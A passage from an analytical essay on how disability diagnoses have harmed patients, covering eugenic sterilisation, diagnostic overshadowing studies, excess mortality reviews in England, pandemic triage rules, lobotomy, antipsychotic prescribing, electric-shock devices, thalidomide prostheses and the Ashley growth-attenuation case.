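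Some scientists knew that the plan would not work even if its assumptions about heredity were right. In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett published a calculation that assumed, like Goddard, that feeble-mindedness came from one recessive gene. On that assumption, only people with two copies of the gene have the condition, and people with one copy can pass it on without showing it. If the gene has frequency *q* in the population and people mate at random, a fraction *q*² of them have the condition. If the state sterilises all of those people before they have children, the gene's frequency after *n* generations is *q*/(1 + *nq*).

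If one person in a hundred is affected, the gene's frequency, *q*, is 0.1. After ten generations, or about 250 years, *q* has fallen only to 0.05, and one person in 400 still has the condition. Reducing this to one in 100,000 takes about 300 generations, which Punnett put at more than 8,000 years. By then, almost all copies of the gene are in people whom no doctor would diagnose. Punnett, who did not oppose eugenics, concluded that eugenists would have to find the carriers. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a supporter of eugenics, replied in 1924 that the same arithmetic gives a fall of about 17 per cent in the first generation alone, which he thought well worth achieving.

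Others challenged the diagnoses or refused to take part. A committee of the American Neurological Association reported in 1936 that it found no sound scientific basis for sterilising people for immorality or bad character, and it opposed compulsory laws. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose studied 1,280 patients in an institution at Colchester and reported in 1938 that their disabilities had many different causes, often several in the same person. In Germany, the psychiatrist Gottfried Ewald refused to become a T4 assessor in 1940 and wrote to his superiors to object. They all diagnosed patients or relied on others who did, so diagnosis did not commit anyone to eugenics. But they were a minority, and the programmes in Germany, Japan and much of America had no difficulty finding doctors.

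Comparing countries supports the same conclusion. In Canada, only Alberta and British Columbia passed sterilisation laws, although doctors in Ontario and Quebec had read the same textbooks. All five Nordic countries, democracies that were building welfare states, passed such laws between 1929 and 1938. The Netherlands and France never did. Catholic opposition kept the laws out of some places, particularly after the Pope condemned eugenic sterilisation in 1930, but it can't explain why some Protestant places didn't pass them either.

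Britain is the most instructive exception, because Galton and much early work on intelligence came from there. In 1931 the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill for voluntary sterilisation. Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and fellow Labour MP, spoke against it, and the House refused by 167 votes to 89. Many Labour members suspected that most of the people sterilised would be working class. However, the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 already allowed the authorities to detain people certified as "defective". A woman with that label could be detained if she was receiving poor relief when she gave birth to an illegitimate child. She could then spend decades in an institution, which prevented her from having more children without sterilising her.

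## How does a disability label lead to medical error?

The boards and courts that ordered sterilisations used diagnoses against the people diagnosed. Most doctors today want to help their disabled patients, so if a diagnosis does harm in an ordinary consultation, it is usually by leading the doctor into a mistake. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds explain how this could happen in the article that Newman-Griffis and colleagues cite for their claim about harm. The article's account is mostly hypothesis, but psychologists have been testing one part of it experimentally since 1982.

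### Four ways to misread a patient

Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds call medical errors that come from missing facts "factical" errors. For example, a doctor may not know that a patient is allergic to penicillin, or may know about the allergy but not that the drug co-fluampicil contains penicillin. In a "schematic" error, the doctor has the facts, or could easily get them, but interprets the patient through assumptions that decide which facts seem to matter. They worry most about the assumption that people with abnormal bodies must experience life differently from other people, and worse. A fuller medical record does little to prevent this sort of error, because the doctor reads the record with the same assumption in mind.

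They think the assumption spoils consultations in four ways. One is testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit because of a prejudice about people like them. In their example, a wheelchair user tells a doctor about a recurring rash and suspects an allergy, but the doctor says the rash is probably from rubbing against the wheelchair. The doctor may be right, but treats the patient unjustly by dropping the suggestion of an allergy without looking into it, because the wheelchair seems to explain everything. The philosopher S. Kay Toombs described a cruder version, in which people she met on visits to the doctor spoke to her husband as if she were not there.

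Doctors may also overestimate how much they know, which Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds call epistemic overconfidence. Doctors often misdiagnose epilepsy in people with intellectual disabilities, because a seizure can resemble the repetitive movements that some of these patients make to stimulate themselves. A doctor who realised how hard the two are to tell apart would ask for tests or a second opinion, but an overconfident one chooses a diagnosis without either. The bioethicist Anita Ho thinks this leaves disabled patients with no good option, because patients who distrust their doctors tend to do worse, but those who trust an overconfident doctor may do even worse.

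In epistemic erasure, a subject never comes up, so the patient says nothing about it that the doctor could disbelieve. For example, doctors who assume that disabled people do not have sex may never ask about it, and so may fail to offer cervical screening or an HIV test.

Epistemic derailing is nearly the reverse, because the disability distracts the doctor from the reason for the visit. As an example, Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds note that doctors often miss depression in people with HIV, perhaps because they assume that anyone would be sad to have the virus. A doctor who is curious about a disability may also ask questions irrelevant to the patient's complaint and never ask the relevant ones. Patients who expect this sometimes leave things out to keep the conversation on track, which gives the doctor even less information.

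These four categories overlap. The rash could equally be a case of derailing, and the missed depression could be overconfidence, so researchers would struggle to count them separately. The article's statistics don't identify a cause either. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds cite a finding that people with cerebral palsy are three times as likely to experience adverse events as adults who had no prior difficulty communicating. But a patient who cannot easily describe a pain is at risk even from a doctor with no prejudice.

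They blame the medical model for the persistence of ableism in medical schools. They define the model as the belief that disability is a personal tragedy or hardship. That definition is closer to what Oliver called the personal tragedy theory. A diagnosis need not imply that belief, but it does provide a ready explanation that a busy or prejudiced doctor can accept too soon.

### Diagnostic overshadowing

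Diagnostic overshadowing means attributing a patient's new symptoms to a known disability and so missing their real cause. The American psychologist Steven Reiss and two colleagues introduced the term in 1982. *A Comparison of Methodologies in a Diagnostic Overshadowing Study* (Thomas, 2003) describes their experiment. The researchers gave two groups of clinicians the same short description of a person with symptoms of schizophrenia, but told one group that the person had average intelligence and the other that the person had a mild intellectual disability. The second group was significantly less likely to diagnose schizophrenia and recommended different treatment.

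The descriptions were otherwise identical, so only the label could have produced the difference. *Diagnostic Overshadowing and Mental-Retardation* (White and colleagues, 1995) pooled the experiments that followed and found a reliable effect of small to moderate size. Thomas reports White and colleagues' estimate that a learning disability lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 20 per cent. *‘Diagnostic Overshadowing’ Amongst Clinicians Working with People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Mason and Scior, 2004) describes a British experiment that sent 686 psychiatrists and clinical psychologists a description of a man with an IQ of either 58 or 108. The 223 who replied recognised more of the symptoms when his IQ was given as 108.

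Later work has made the effect look weaker. Thomas pointed out that researchers had shown it clearly only with one kind of short written case, and that two studies that changed the format did not clearly find it. The systematic review *Diagnostic Overshadowing of Psychological Disorders in People With Intellectual Disability* (2024) covers 25 studies, a third of which found no overshadowing. The reviewers rated the evidence as low quality because many studies were old or small and some had flawed statistical analyses.

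*How intellectual disability may bias psychologists' clinical impressions* (2025) reports a larger experiment designed to correct these faults. Researchers randomly assigned 318 licensed psychologists to a client with or without an intellectual disability, presented in either a written case or a video of a mock interview. The psychologists rated schizophrenia as slightly less likely when the client had the disability. When they described the case in their own words, 96 per cent of those given the disabled client mentioned a possible mental health diagnosis. Few of them had overlooked the illness, though some may have been less sure which illness it was.

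Some of the remaining difference may be good judgement. Thomas notes that people with learning disabilities may take a diagnostic question too literally, agree with whatever the interviewer suggests, or have trouble separating real experiences from imagined ones. Someone who says yes when asked about hearing voices may mean that they can hear the neighbours. A clinician could be right to be less certain of schizophrenia on that evidence, provided they then ask the family what has changed. Clinicians can't ask further questions about a written case, so their answers don't show which of them would have checked.

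All these experiments are about missing a mental illness. Missing a physical illness matters more for a patient's survival, and Hassiotis, in *Illness in people with intellectual disabilities*, includes physical symptoms in the definition of diagnostic overshadowing. Writers also apply the term to patients with a psychiatric diagnosis. *Diagnostic overshadowing*, an analysis of how writers use the phrase, limits the term to physical complaints that clinicians blame on an existing psychological illness and treats the intellectual disability cases as a separate phenomenon.

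Yamauchi, Shiga and colleagues (2019), in *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*, tested psychiatric overshadowing on 207 trainee doctors in Japan. Each trainee read eight cases of 55-year-old men with physical complaints and made decisions such as whether to order an electrocardiogram. Six senior doctors had agreed beforehand which decisions were appropriate. Each case was written with and without extra background, and each trainee saw half the cases in each form. Trainees made more mistakes when the background included schizophrenia. The difference was significant for men with unexplained symptoms such as chest pain or dizziness, but not for men whose cases came with a diagnosis such as heart failure. Overshadowing should produce this pattern, because doctors can mistakenly attribute symptoms to schizophrenia only when they don't already have another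 explanation.

The experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of schizophrenia. In three of the four cases that mentioned it, the man also visited the hospital often, which might annoy a doctor by itself. However, in a third set of cases, the men received free care as welfare recipients, and most of them were frequent visitors too. Yamauchi and colleagues reported a significant drop in accuracy only for schizophrenia.

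Nobody knows how often this happens in real clinics. *It's not in my head*, a study of patients with mental health and substance use conditions, cites interviews in which emergency staff recalled two such patients who died and five who suffered permanent damage after delayed investigation or treatment. Staff can recall only the cases that someone eventually recognised. If a doctor writes that a patient's distress is "behavioural" and nobody looks further, the diagnosis will look ordinary in the notes, and a language model trained on them would have no sign that it was wrong.

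### Deaths in England

England has examined the deaths of people with learning disabilities more closely than most countries. After the charity Mencap publicised six deaths in NHS care in 2007, the government commissioned a confidential inquiry, led by Pauline Heslop at the University of Bristol. Her team reviewed 247 deaths of people with learning disabilities in the south-west between 2010 and 2012 and, for comparison, 58 deaths of people without them. Men with learning disabilities died at a median age of 65, 13 years younger than men in the general population, and women at 63, 20 years younger. Thirty-seven per cent of the deaths of people with learning disabilities had causes that good health care can usually prevent or treat, compared with 13 per cent of deaths in the general population.

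The reviewers also found that staff had failed to adjust care as people's needs changed and had not followed the law on patients who lack the capacity to decide. They found that carers felt nobody listened to them. Carers are often the first to notice that someone who doesn't speak is in pain, so ignoring them can do the same damage as ignoring the patient. But the reviewers also listed unsuitable housing, which has little to do with how a doctor interprets symptoms.

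Learning from Lives and Deaths (LeDeR), a national programme, now reviews deaths across England, and its latest report covers deaths in 2024. According to Kingston University's *Fall in avoidable deaths for people with learning disabilities*, 39 per cent of the adults with learning disabilities who died that year died of avoidable causes, down from 46.3 per cent in 2021 but still almost double the general rate. Hughes (2026), in *VODG Responds to LeDeR 2024 Report*, reports that they died 19 years younger on average than the general population, and that this LeDeR report will be the last in its current form.

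*Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death* (2026), which uses LeDeR data from 2021 to 2023, defines an avoidable death as one before the age of 75 from a cause on an international list of preventable and treatable conditions. The definition does not consider the care a person received, so it includes a death from epilepsy at 40 even if the doctors did everything right and excludes a death from a missed infection at 80. The median age at death in the general population was 81.9, so more than half of its deaths came too late to count as avoidable. This makes the gap between the two groups look wider than any difference in their care. The fall since 2021 is also hard to interpret, because Covid-19 is on the list and killed far more people in 2021 than in 2024.

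Reviewers' judgements of the care itself come closer to measuring error. The BBC's *Adults with learning disabilities die 20 years early, report finds* gives figures from the previous LeDeR report, in which 37 per cent of the deaths involved some delay in care or treatment and 28 per cent involved a failure to meet guidelines. Those figures are provisional at best, because King's College London retracted that report in December 2025 over what the health minister Ahmed (2026), in *People with a Learning Disability and Autistic People*, called a technical issue with the data. It published a corrected version the next month. Even sound figures would need to be compared with those for other patients, who also wait too long.

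### What doctors think disabled lives are like

A doctor who thinks a patient's life is hardly worth living might try less hard to save it. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues surveyed 714 practising American doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021). Of these doctors, 82.4 per cent said people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. Only 40.7 per cent were very confident that they could give disabled patients the same quality of care as other patients, and 56.5 per cent strongly agreed that they welcomed them.

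The last two answers are more troubling than the first. A doctor who says that disabled people have worse lives may be thinking of pain, or of poverty and inaccessible housing. A member of UPIAS could have given the same answer because of poverty and housing. The survey also recorded only the doctors' opinions, not how they treated patients.

Disabled people often rate their quality of life higher than doctors do. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. About 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to imagine such lives as miserable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox". In a 1994 study by Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues, only 18 per cent of emergency care staff imagined they would be glad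 to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92 per cent of people living with one said they were. Peña-Guzmán and Reynolds cite evidence that health professionals rate disabled people's lives even lower than the general public does.

The usual explanation is that outsiders picture the injury rather than the life that follows it. Reynolds and Timpe make this case in *Disability and Social Epistemology*, where they defend the philosopher L. A. Paul. Paul holds that people generally cannot judge what a life-changing experience would be worth to them until they have had it, except when the outcome is obviously terrible, such as being eaten alive by sharks or having their legs amputated without anaesthetic. The philosophers Campbell and Mosquera object that no clear line separates the two kinds of experience. Reynolds and Timpe answer that Paul's theory is about experiences that change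 who a person is, and that the horror of an amputation is a poor guide to the years that follow. Emergency staff mostly see patients in the first days after an injury. Many people who become paraplegic are depressed or suicidal, especially in the first year, but many of them later come to enjoy their lives.

In a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people recorded their mood on handheld computers when prompted through the day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, but healthy people who tried to predict life on dialysis expected to feel much worse. Recording a mood requires much less comparison than rating a whole life, so the result suggests that adaptation can be real, and that disabled people who call their lives good may not simply have lowered their expectations or mean "good for someone in my position". Dialysis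 is treatment for an illness, so the result may not carry over to every disability.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes draws a stronger conclusion from the same testimony. She argues that a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off, and that most of the disadvantage comes from how society treats disabled people. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that this view makes it hard to explain why causing someone's disability is wrong. Barnes answers that interfering with someone's body without good reason is wrong anyway, and that the change itself can be very hard on the person. The testimony cannot settle the dispute, because a person can enjoy life and still wish to be rid of an impairment.

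When doctors decide how aggressively to treat someone, they are partly predicting how that person will value the life that follows, and they have predicted this badly. The evidence is less informative about people with profound intellectual disabilities because the studies rely on people who can answer questions.

### Resuscitation and ventilators in the pandemic

In early 2020, hospitals expected to run short of ventilators, and officials wrote rules about who should go without. On 20 March, the English guidance body NICE told hospitals to score adults with Covid-19 on a frailty scale designed for older people when considering intensive care. The scale gives a high score to anyone who depends on others for washing and dressing, so a healthy 30-year-old with cerebral palsy could have received a score similar to that of a dying 90-year-old. After disability groups protested, NICE said on 25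 March that staff should not use the scale for people under 65 or for people with stable long-term disabilities.

Alabama's 2010 emergency plan went further and named intellectual disability in its criteria, describing people with severe "mental retardation" as possibly poor candidates for ventilators. After the US health department's civil rights office took up a complaint, Alabama agreed in April 2020 to stop using the plan. *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization* (Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues, 2026) reports that many protocols elsewhere also gave disabled people the lowest priority, and that political and legal pressure led to more neutral language. That language still left individual doctors with wide discretion.

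Britain had a related dispute over resuscitation. A DNACPR order means staff should not try to restart a patient's heart if it stops, and it should not affect any other treatment. Resuscitation often fails in very ill patients and can injure them, so an order can be the right decision for a particular person. In spring 2020, families and care providers reported that general practices were proposing orders for whole groups of residents, including people with learning disabilities. Doctors' organisations and the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, called group decisions unacceptable.

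The commission reported in March 2021 that care providers had told it about 9,679 orders made since the start of the pandemic. Of these, 508 (5.2 per cent) were made without the agreement of the person, a relative or a carer. It also heard from 119 providers who believed that people in their care had been subject to blanket decisions. These figures cover all adult social care, including care homes, where most residents are old, so they don't show how often disability was the reason. The LeDeR report of 2019 has better evidence on that point, though it predates the pandemic. Its reviewers found 19 cases in which the form gave "learning disabilities" or "Down's syndrome" as the reason for not attempting resuscitation, although neither is a reason resuscitation would fail.

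Hospitals rarely document how they choose between patients, so Mor and colleagues studied the choice in an experiment. They asked 125 Israeli doctors and final-year medical students to rank eight imaginary men for ventilators. All the men were 50 and had pneumonia with respiratory failure. Four had been paralysed from the waist down since the age of 22. The men also differed in whether they had children or a job, and each paralysed man had a counterpart who was identical apart from the paralysis. Participants could rank any number of men equal first.

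Even so, 77 of the 125 participants, or 61.6 per cent, ranked at least one paralysed man below his counterpart. The rate was 67.1 per cent among doctors and 44.1 per cent among students. Forty-eight participants ranked the paralysed man lower in all four pairs. Mor and colleagues chose paralysis of the legs because people who have it can be as fit as anyone else, and participants who gave more weight to prognosis were not significantly more likely to rank the paralysed men lower.

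Participants who gave more weight to the patients' social and family roles were more likely to rank paralysed men lower. That finding is partly circular, because Mor and colleagues counted "the fact that the patient is paralyzed" as a social consideration, and people who admit that paralysis influenced them will naturally have done so. The researchers recruited participants through social media and professional contacts and showed everyone the men in the same order, so the percentages may not hold for Israeli doctors in general. A real decision would also involve colleagues and hospital rules.

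### Other explanations for worse outcomes

Much of the gap in survival would probably remain even if no doctor were prejudiced. Disabled people often have serious illnesses that their disability helps to cause. In *Avoidable mortality, clinical outcomes and determinants of premature death*, 63 per cent of the adults with severe or profound intellectual disability who died had difficulty swallowing, which can let food into the lungs and cause pneumonia, and 36.1 per cent had epilepsy. Their median age at death was 57.9, compared with 65.0 for adults with a mild or moderate disability. Both groups had the same broad label, so the label alone cannot explain the seven-year difference.

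The pattern in children is similar. *The association between disability and mortality among children and adolescents* (2026) pools studies from several countries and finds that disabled children die at 5.31 times the rate of their peers, and children with neurological disabilities at 11.71 times. Some neurological conditions are fatal even with good care, but others lead to treatable illnesses. King's College London's *Nearly half of deaths among adults with Down syndrome* lists epilepsy and pneumonia as the leading treatable causes of death among adults with the condition. Someone with more illnesses needs more care, so having them doesn't excuse a failure to provide it.

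Inaccessible services probably matter a great deal too. *Barriers to Vaccination* (Ditzel, Bokor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 29.1 per cent of people with a learning disability aged 16 to 65 had a flu vaccination in 2024–25. It also reports, from interviews and focus groups with 20 people with learning disabilities and 10 family carers, that most were willing to have vaccinations, but that information was hard to follow and clinics were unsuitable. A clinic can send an unreadable letter without anyone misjudging a patient. On the social model, this is still disabling treatment, and a change in doctors' attitudes would not fix it unless someone also rewrote the letter.

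Lack of time can lead to overshadowing. In *General practitioners’ experiences of providing somatic care*, family doctors said that short consultations made it harder to tell whether a symptom came from physical illness, medication or mental illness, and that avoiding the mistake took extra time during and after the appointment. Training could plausibly help, but there is little evidence that it does. Only eight participants in the ventilator experiment had been trained to treat disabled people, too few to show whether the training helped.

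Poverty affects health before a patient reaches a doctor. Eric Emerson and Chris Hatton estimated in 2007 that social and economic disadvantage might account for 20 to 50 per cent of the extra risk of poor health among British children with intellectual disabilities. Some of that poverty may result from the disability, since parents often give up work to care for their child.

The randomised experiments are the best evidence that the label itself changes decisions, because nothing else about the patients differed, or almost nothing in the Japanese experiment. The effect was small on psychologists' diagnoses and larger on the ranking of patients for ventilators, but all the patients were imaginary. Alabama's plan and the 19 resuscitation forms concerned real patients, and both give the label in writing as a reason. The mortality reviews cannot isolate the label's effect, because the people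 they compare also differ in illness, income and ability to communicate.

A label can also protect patients. In England, people aged 14 and over who are on their general practice's learning disability register are entitled to an annual health check, which gives a doctor time to look for illnesses that the patient may not report. Many adults with mild learning disabilities are not on a register. These patients have no label that could mislead a doctor, but they also aren't invited for the check.

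## When has treatment done disabled people more harm than good?

A disability label can also lead doctors to overtreat. Newman-Griffis and colleagues list unnecessary interventions among the harms, alongside eugenics and medical error. But almost every treatment that later looked cruel had doctors who thought it necessary, so we need a test for whether an intervention is unnecessary.

A workable test is to call an intervention unnecessary if it fails any of three conditions. First, doctors must have good reason, on the evidence of the time, to expect it to improve the patient's health or serve the patient's own aims. Second, there must be no less drastic option likely to bring the same benefit. Third, its main purpose must not be to make the patient look normal or to make them easier for other people to manage. A lifelike artificial hand passes if an adult asks for it, because looking ordinary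 is then the patient's own aim. Cases involving small children or people who cannot express a choice are harder to judge, because somebody else has to say what the patient's aims are. Compulsory sterilisation clearly fails, since nobody expected it to improve the patient's health.

### Lobotomy

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced lobotomy, also called leucotomy, in 1935 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. A surgeon drilled holes in the skull and destroyed some of the nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. According to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, Moniz reported substantial improvement in 14 of his first 20 patients, and in 1937 he called the operation "always safe" without mentioning any adverse events.

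The neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts made lobotomy popular in the United States. Freeman later promoted a quicker version, done through the eye socket, which he thought suited overcrowded hospitals. *From lobotomy to connectomics* (González, Rumià and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of operations in this period at up to 60,000, some of them done outside an operating room and without a neurosurgeon. Surgeons in England and Wales did more than 10,000 between 1942 and 1954.

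British doctors were generally more selective than Freeman. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) describes every patient who had the surgery at the Bristol mental hospitals in the operation's first decade there. The doctors chose people who had not responded to other treatment and had almost no chance of recovering unaided. Three-quarters had schizophrenia, and most of the others had chronic depression. A year after the operation, which killed five patients, about 30 per cent were out of hospital, 35 per cent were still there but improved, and 31 per cent were no better.

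Hare concluded that lobotomy was "on the whole of value", but he had no comparison group and thought it was too late to set one up. Worthing and colleagues had compared lobotomy patients with similar patients from earlier years and estimated that the operation raised discharges by at least 10 per cent. Hare distrusted that figure because discharge rates varied with the hospital, the decade and the enthusiasm of the staff. The same objection applies to his own 30 per cent. Discharge is also a poor measure of how a patient feels, because a hospital might well send home a patient who had stopped causing trouble. González and colleagues note that the operation left some people apathetic or changed their personalities.

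Drawing on hospital records from Devon, *Family influence and psychiatric care* finds very little evidence that staff there used the new physical treatments merely for social control. Relatives often asked for these treatments, especially psychosurgery and electroconvulsive therapy. But doctors played down the risks of several treatments in letters to families, and some relatives agreed to electroconvulsive therapy knowing that the patient had refused it, so a relative's request is weak evidence of what the patient wanted.

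Lobotomy declined in the 1950s, when chlorpromazine and other drugs gave hospitals an alternative and the public began to hear about the operation's effects. Before then, a doctor in Bristol could truthfully say that nothing less drastic had worked. The doctor would have found it much harder to justify expecting a benefit, because nobody had run a controlled trial after fifteen years and thousands of operations.

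### Drugs for behaviour

Chlorpromazine was the first of the antipsychotics, a class of drugs for schizophrenia and other psychoses. Doctors also give them to people with intellectual disabilities for "challenging behaviour", meaning conduct, such as aggression or self-injury, that endangers someone or keeps the person out of ordinary places.

*Mental illness, challenging behaviour, and psychotropic drug prescribing* (Sheehan, Hassiotis and colleagues, 2015) examined the records of 33,016 adults with intellectual disabilities at 571 British general practices. When the adults entered the study, 21 per cent had a record of mental illness, but 49 per cent had been prescribed a psychotropic drug (one that acts on mood, thought or behaviour) at some point. By the end of the study, 9,135 had received an antipsychotic, and 71 per cent of those had no record of severe mental illness. People with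 a record of challenging behaviour started antipsychotics at about twice the rate of others, after adjustment for their psychiatric diagnoses.

The gap between 49 and 21 per cent overstates the problem. Some mood stabilisers also prevent seizures, and nearly a quarter of these adults had epilepsy. A doctor may also have good reason to prescribe an antipsychotic for complicated depression. Among patients without intellectual disabilities, about half of antipsychotic prescriptions go to people with no severe mental illness on record, so it is fairer to compare the 71 per cent with 50 per cent than with zero. The excess is still large, and 26 per cent of the adults who received antipsychotics had neither a severe mental illness nor challenging behaviour on record.

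It is uncertain whether antipsychotics help with challenging behaviour. *Antipsychotic medication for behaviors that challenge in individuals with intellectual disabilities* (Pascucci, Gerber and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by Tyrer and colleagues in which 86 adults received risperidone, haloperidol or a placebo. After four weeks, aggression scores had fallen by 58 per cent on risperidone, 65 per cent on haloperidol and 79 per cent on the placebo. Perhaps the extra attention during the trial helped, or the adults had joined when their behaviour was at its worst and would have calmed down anyway. In another trial, risperidone did reduce irritability, but 70 per cent of participants gained weight, and the adults gained an average of six kilograms in 46 weeks.

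The results for children are better. *Pharmacological interventions for challenging behaviour in children with intellectual disabilities* pools five trials with 325 participants and finds that risperidone reduced challenging behaviour by about one standard deviation more than placebo did, a large effect. A doctor prescribing it to a child who is injuring himself has evidence that it helps, at least in the short term.

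Stopping antipsychotics seems safe for many people with intellectual disabilities, but not all. In one trial in *Deprescribing psychotropic medicines for behaviours that challenge in people with intellectual disabilities*, 98 people came off the drugs over 14 or 28 weeks, and their behaviour improved on average. In another, 20 people suddenly stopped taking the antipsychotic zuclopenthixol and behaved worse than the 19 who stayed on it.

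Guidelines in Britain and elsewhere advise doctors to try other approaches before using antipsychotics for behaviour. Those approaches need skilled staff, and a prescription is easier to arrange. One mother told Learning Disability Today that carers had used drugs to manage her son's behaviour, which she called a "form of abuse". She said she had to complain before his psychiatrist would set up a plan to reduce the drugs.

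NHS England has run the STOMP campaign ("stopping over medication of people with a learning disability, autism or both") since 2016. In 2017–18, 15.5 per cent of people on general practices' learning disability registers were taking antipsychotics. The latest figure, for 2024–25, is 13.8 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent of other patients, according to NHS England's *Health and Care of People with Learning Disabilities*. Hatton (2026) reports in *The Health and Care of People with Learning Disabilities dataset* that the share taking them without a diagnosis of severe mental illness fell from 9.3 per cent in 2020–21 to 8.2 per cent. These statistics cover only 54.6 per cent of patients in England and are not directly comparable with those of Sheehan and colleagues, who counted anyone who had ever had a prescription.

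The campaign explains only part of the decline. Sheehan and colleagues found that new antipsychotic prescriptions were already falling by 4 per cent a year between 1999 and 2013. *Antipsychotic Prescribing Trends for Autistic Adults with and without Intellectual Disability* (Sadik, Pardiñas and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of autistic adults with intellectual disabilities who took antipsychotics fell from 44 per cent in 2001 to 22 per cent in 2023, and that the fall began well before the campaign. Antidepressant use among people with learning disabilities, however, rose to 22.4 per cent in 2024–25, twice the rate in other patients. More than one in ten people with learning disabilities who had no diagnosis of depression were taking an antidepressant. Not every country has followed England. *A whole population-based cohort study of the trajectory of the prevalence* reports that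 the share of adults with intellectual disabilities in the Czech Republic who took any psychotropic drug rose from 55 to 59 per cent between 2010 and 2022.

The same patients may also go without drugs they need. Sheehan and colleagues found that general practitioners were no more likely to record new anxiety or depression in adults with intellectual disabilities than in other people, although other research suggests that these adults are at higher risk. Some of them probably have untreated depression that a doctor has mistaken for bad behaviour.

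### Electric shocks in Massachusetts

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, uses electric shocks to stop aggression and self-injury. Some residents wear a device with electrodes on the skin, which staff trigger by remote control. The shocks are a punishment given to people who are awake, unlike electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient, usually to treat severe depression. No other institution in the United States is known to use the devices. *FDA Misses Deadline to Ban Electric Shock Devices* (2026) reports that the practice affects 54 of the center's 347 residents.

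The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, banned them for this purpose in 2020. The centre sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the ban in July 2021. As Disability Scoop's *Court Won’t Reconsider FDA Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Disabilities* (2021) explains, the judges held that the agency could ban a device altogether but not for only some uses. Congress changed the law in December 2022 to give the agency that power, and the FDA proposed the ban again in 2024. It missed its May 2026 target for publishing a final rule, and none appears to have followed by early December, so the centre can still use the devices.

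RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices* lists pain, burns, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among the harms that concerned the agency. The centre's director, Glenda Crookes, acknowledges that a two-second shock is painful but says staff need approval from the resident's family and a judge before using the device, according to PureSource News. Parents who defend the treatment say it stopped their children from maiming themselves after drugs and other therapies had failed. If they are right, a ban could leave those residents worse off. The centre complained in 2020 that FDA officials had refused to meet the parents.

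The FDA named positive behavioural support and medication as alternatives to the shocks, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities*. Positive behavioural support means finding out what provokes the behaviour and teaching the person another way to respond. The trial by Tyrer and colleagues gives little reason to expect medication to help adults much. But the evidence for the shocks is weaker than the evidence for the drugs, because it comes mainly from case reports and the centre's own records.

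The centre's history also counts against it. In 2002 staff gave an eighteen-year-old, Andre McCollins, 31 shocks in one day, beginning when he refused to take off his coat, which put nobody at risk of injury. In 2007 they gave one resident 77 shocks and another 29 on the orders of a caller pretending to be a supervisor. Staff have used the device to make residents obey, whatever it may do for a few people who would otherwise blind themselves.

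### Artificial limbs for thalidomide children

Appearance mattered more in the treatment of children affected by thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women between 1957 and 1961. About 10,000 babies worldwide survived to birth with impairments caused by the drug. Many had very short arms or legs, or hands attached close to the shoulder.

Governments in West Germany, Britain and Canada paid for artificial limbs, including arms powered by compressed carbon dioxide. Hospitals fitted them to toddlers. The arms were heavy, hot and slow, had no sense of touch, and covered the short arms and fingers that the children already used. Many children could eat, write and dress more easily with their feet, and many stopped wearing the arms as soon as adults let them. Some surgeons removed fingers or feet to make an artificial limb fit, and a child who later rejected the limb could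 not get those back.

The doctors had few precedents, and they reasonably feared for children growing up in a world built for people with hands. So a first attempt at fitting the arms could pass the test, but continuing to press them on a child who managed better without them could not. In a 1993 lecture, Oliver criticised doctors for attaching similar importance to walking, when a wheelchair may get someone about faster and with less pain.

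A disabled person can want a similar device. *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia* (Craig, 2026) describes Devin Hamilton, a New York man with cerebral palsy who tried a robotic arm on his wheelchair for several months during the pandemic. He used a joystick to make it feed him, shave him and open pill bottles. The arm can cost more than $50,000, and the state agency for people with developmental disabilities refused to pay, so Hamilton had to go to court to get it. He had chosen the arm himself after trying it, and it added to what he could do without covering up anything he already used.

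### The Ashley case

In 2004 surgeons at Seattle Children's Hospital removed the womb and breast buds of a six-year-old girl known publicly only as Ashley. She had a severe and permanent brain impairment, could not sit up or talk, and was fed through a tube. After the surgery, doctors gave her high doses of oestrogen for more than two years, which made her bones stop growing early and kept her small.

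Daniel Gunther, who treated her, and Douglas Diekema, a paediatrician and ethicist at the hospital, published the case in 2006 and called the treatment "growth attenuation". They argued that her parents could lift a smaller child more easily, and so could keep her at home and take her on outings. In their view, being short would do her little harm, because she would never face the social disadvantages that short people do. Doctors had given oestrogen to unusually tall girls for decades, so they knew something about its risks, which include blood clots. Removing her womb would spare her periods. Her parents added that breasts would be uncomfortable under the straps of her wheelchair.

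Critics replied that hoists and paid carers could have made Ashley easier to lift without altering her body. Kafer, who set out the relational model, objected that the doctors and parents had described Ashley's mind and body as out of step, and so had treated a disabled girl's ordinary growth into a woman as something to prevent. In 2010 Diekema and Norman Fost answered a long list of such objections. They argued that a hoist is no substitute for being carried by a parent, and that a child should not have to wait for society to provide better services.

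Their reply is partly convincing, because what helped Ashley's carers could also help her. Someone who cannot move herself depends on other people for nearly everything she enjoys. But no study had compared children who had the treatment with similar children who had good equipment and help at home, so the doctors were guessing how large the benefit would be. Removing the breast buds is harder to defend than limiting her height, since a different harness would have been a much smaller change.

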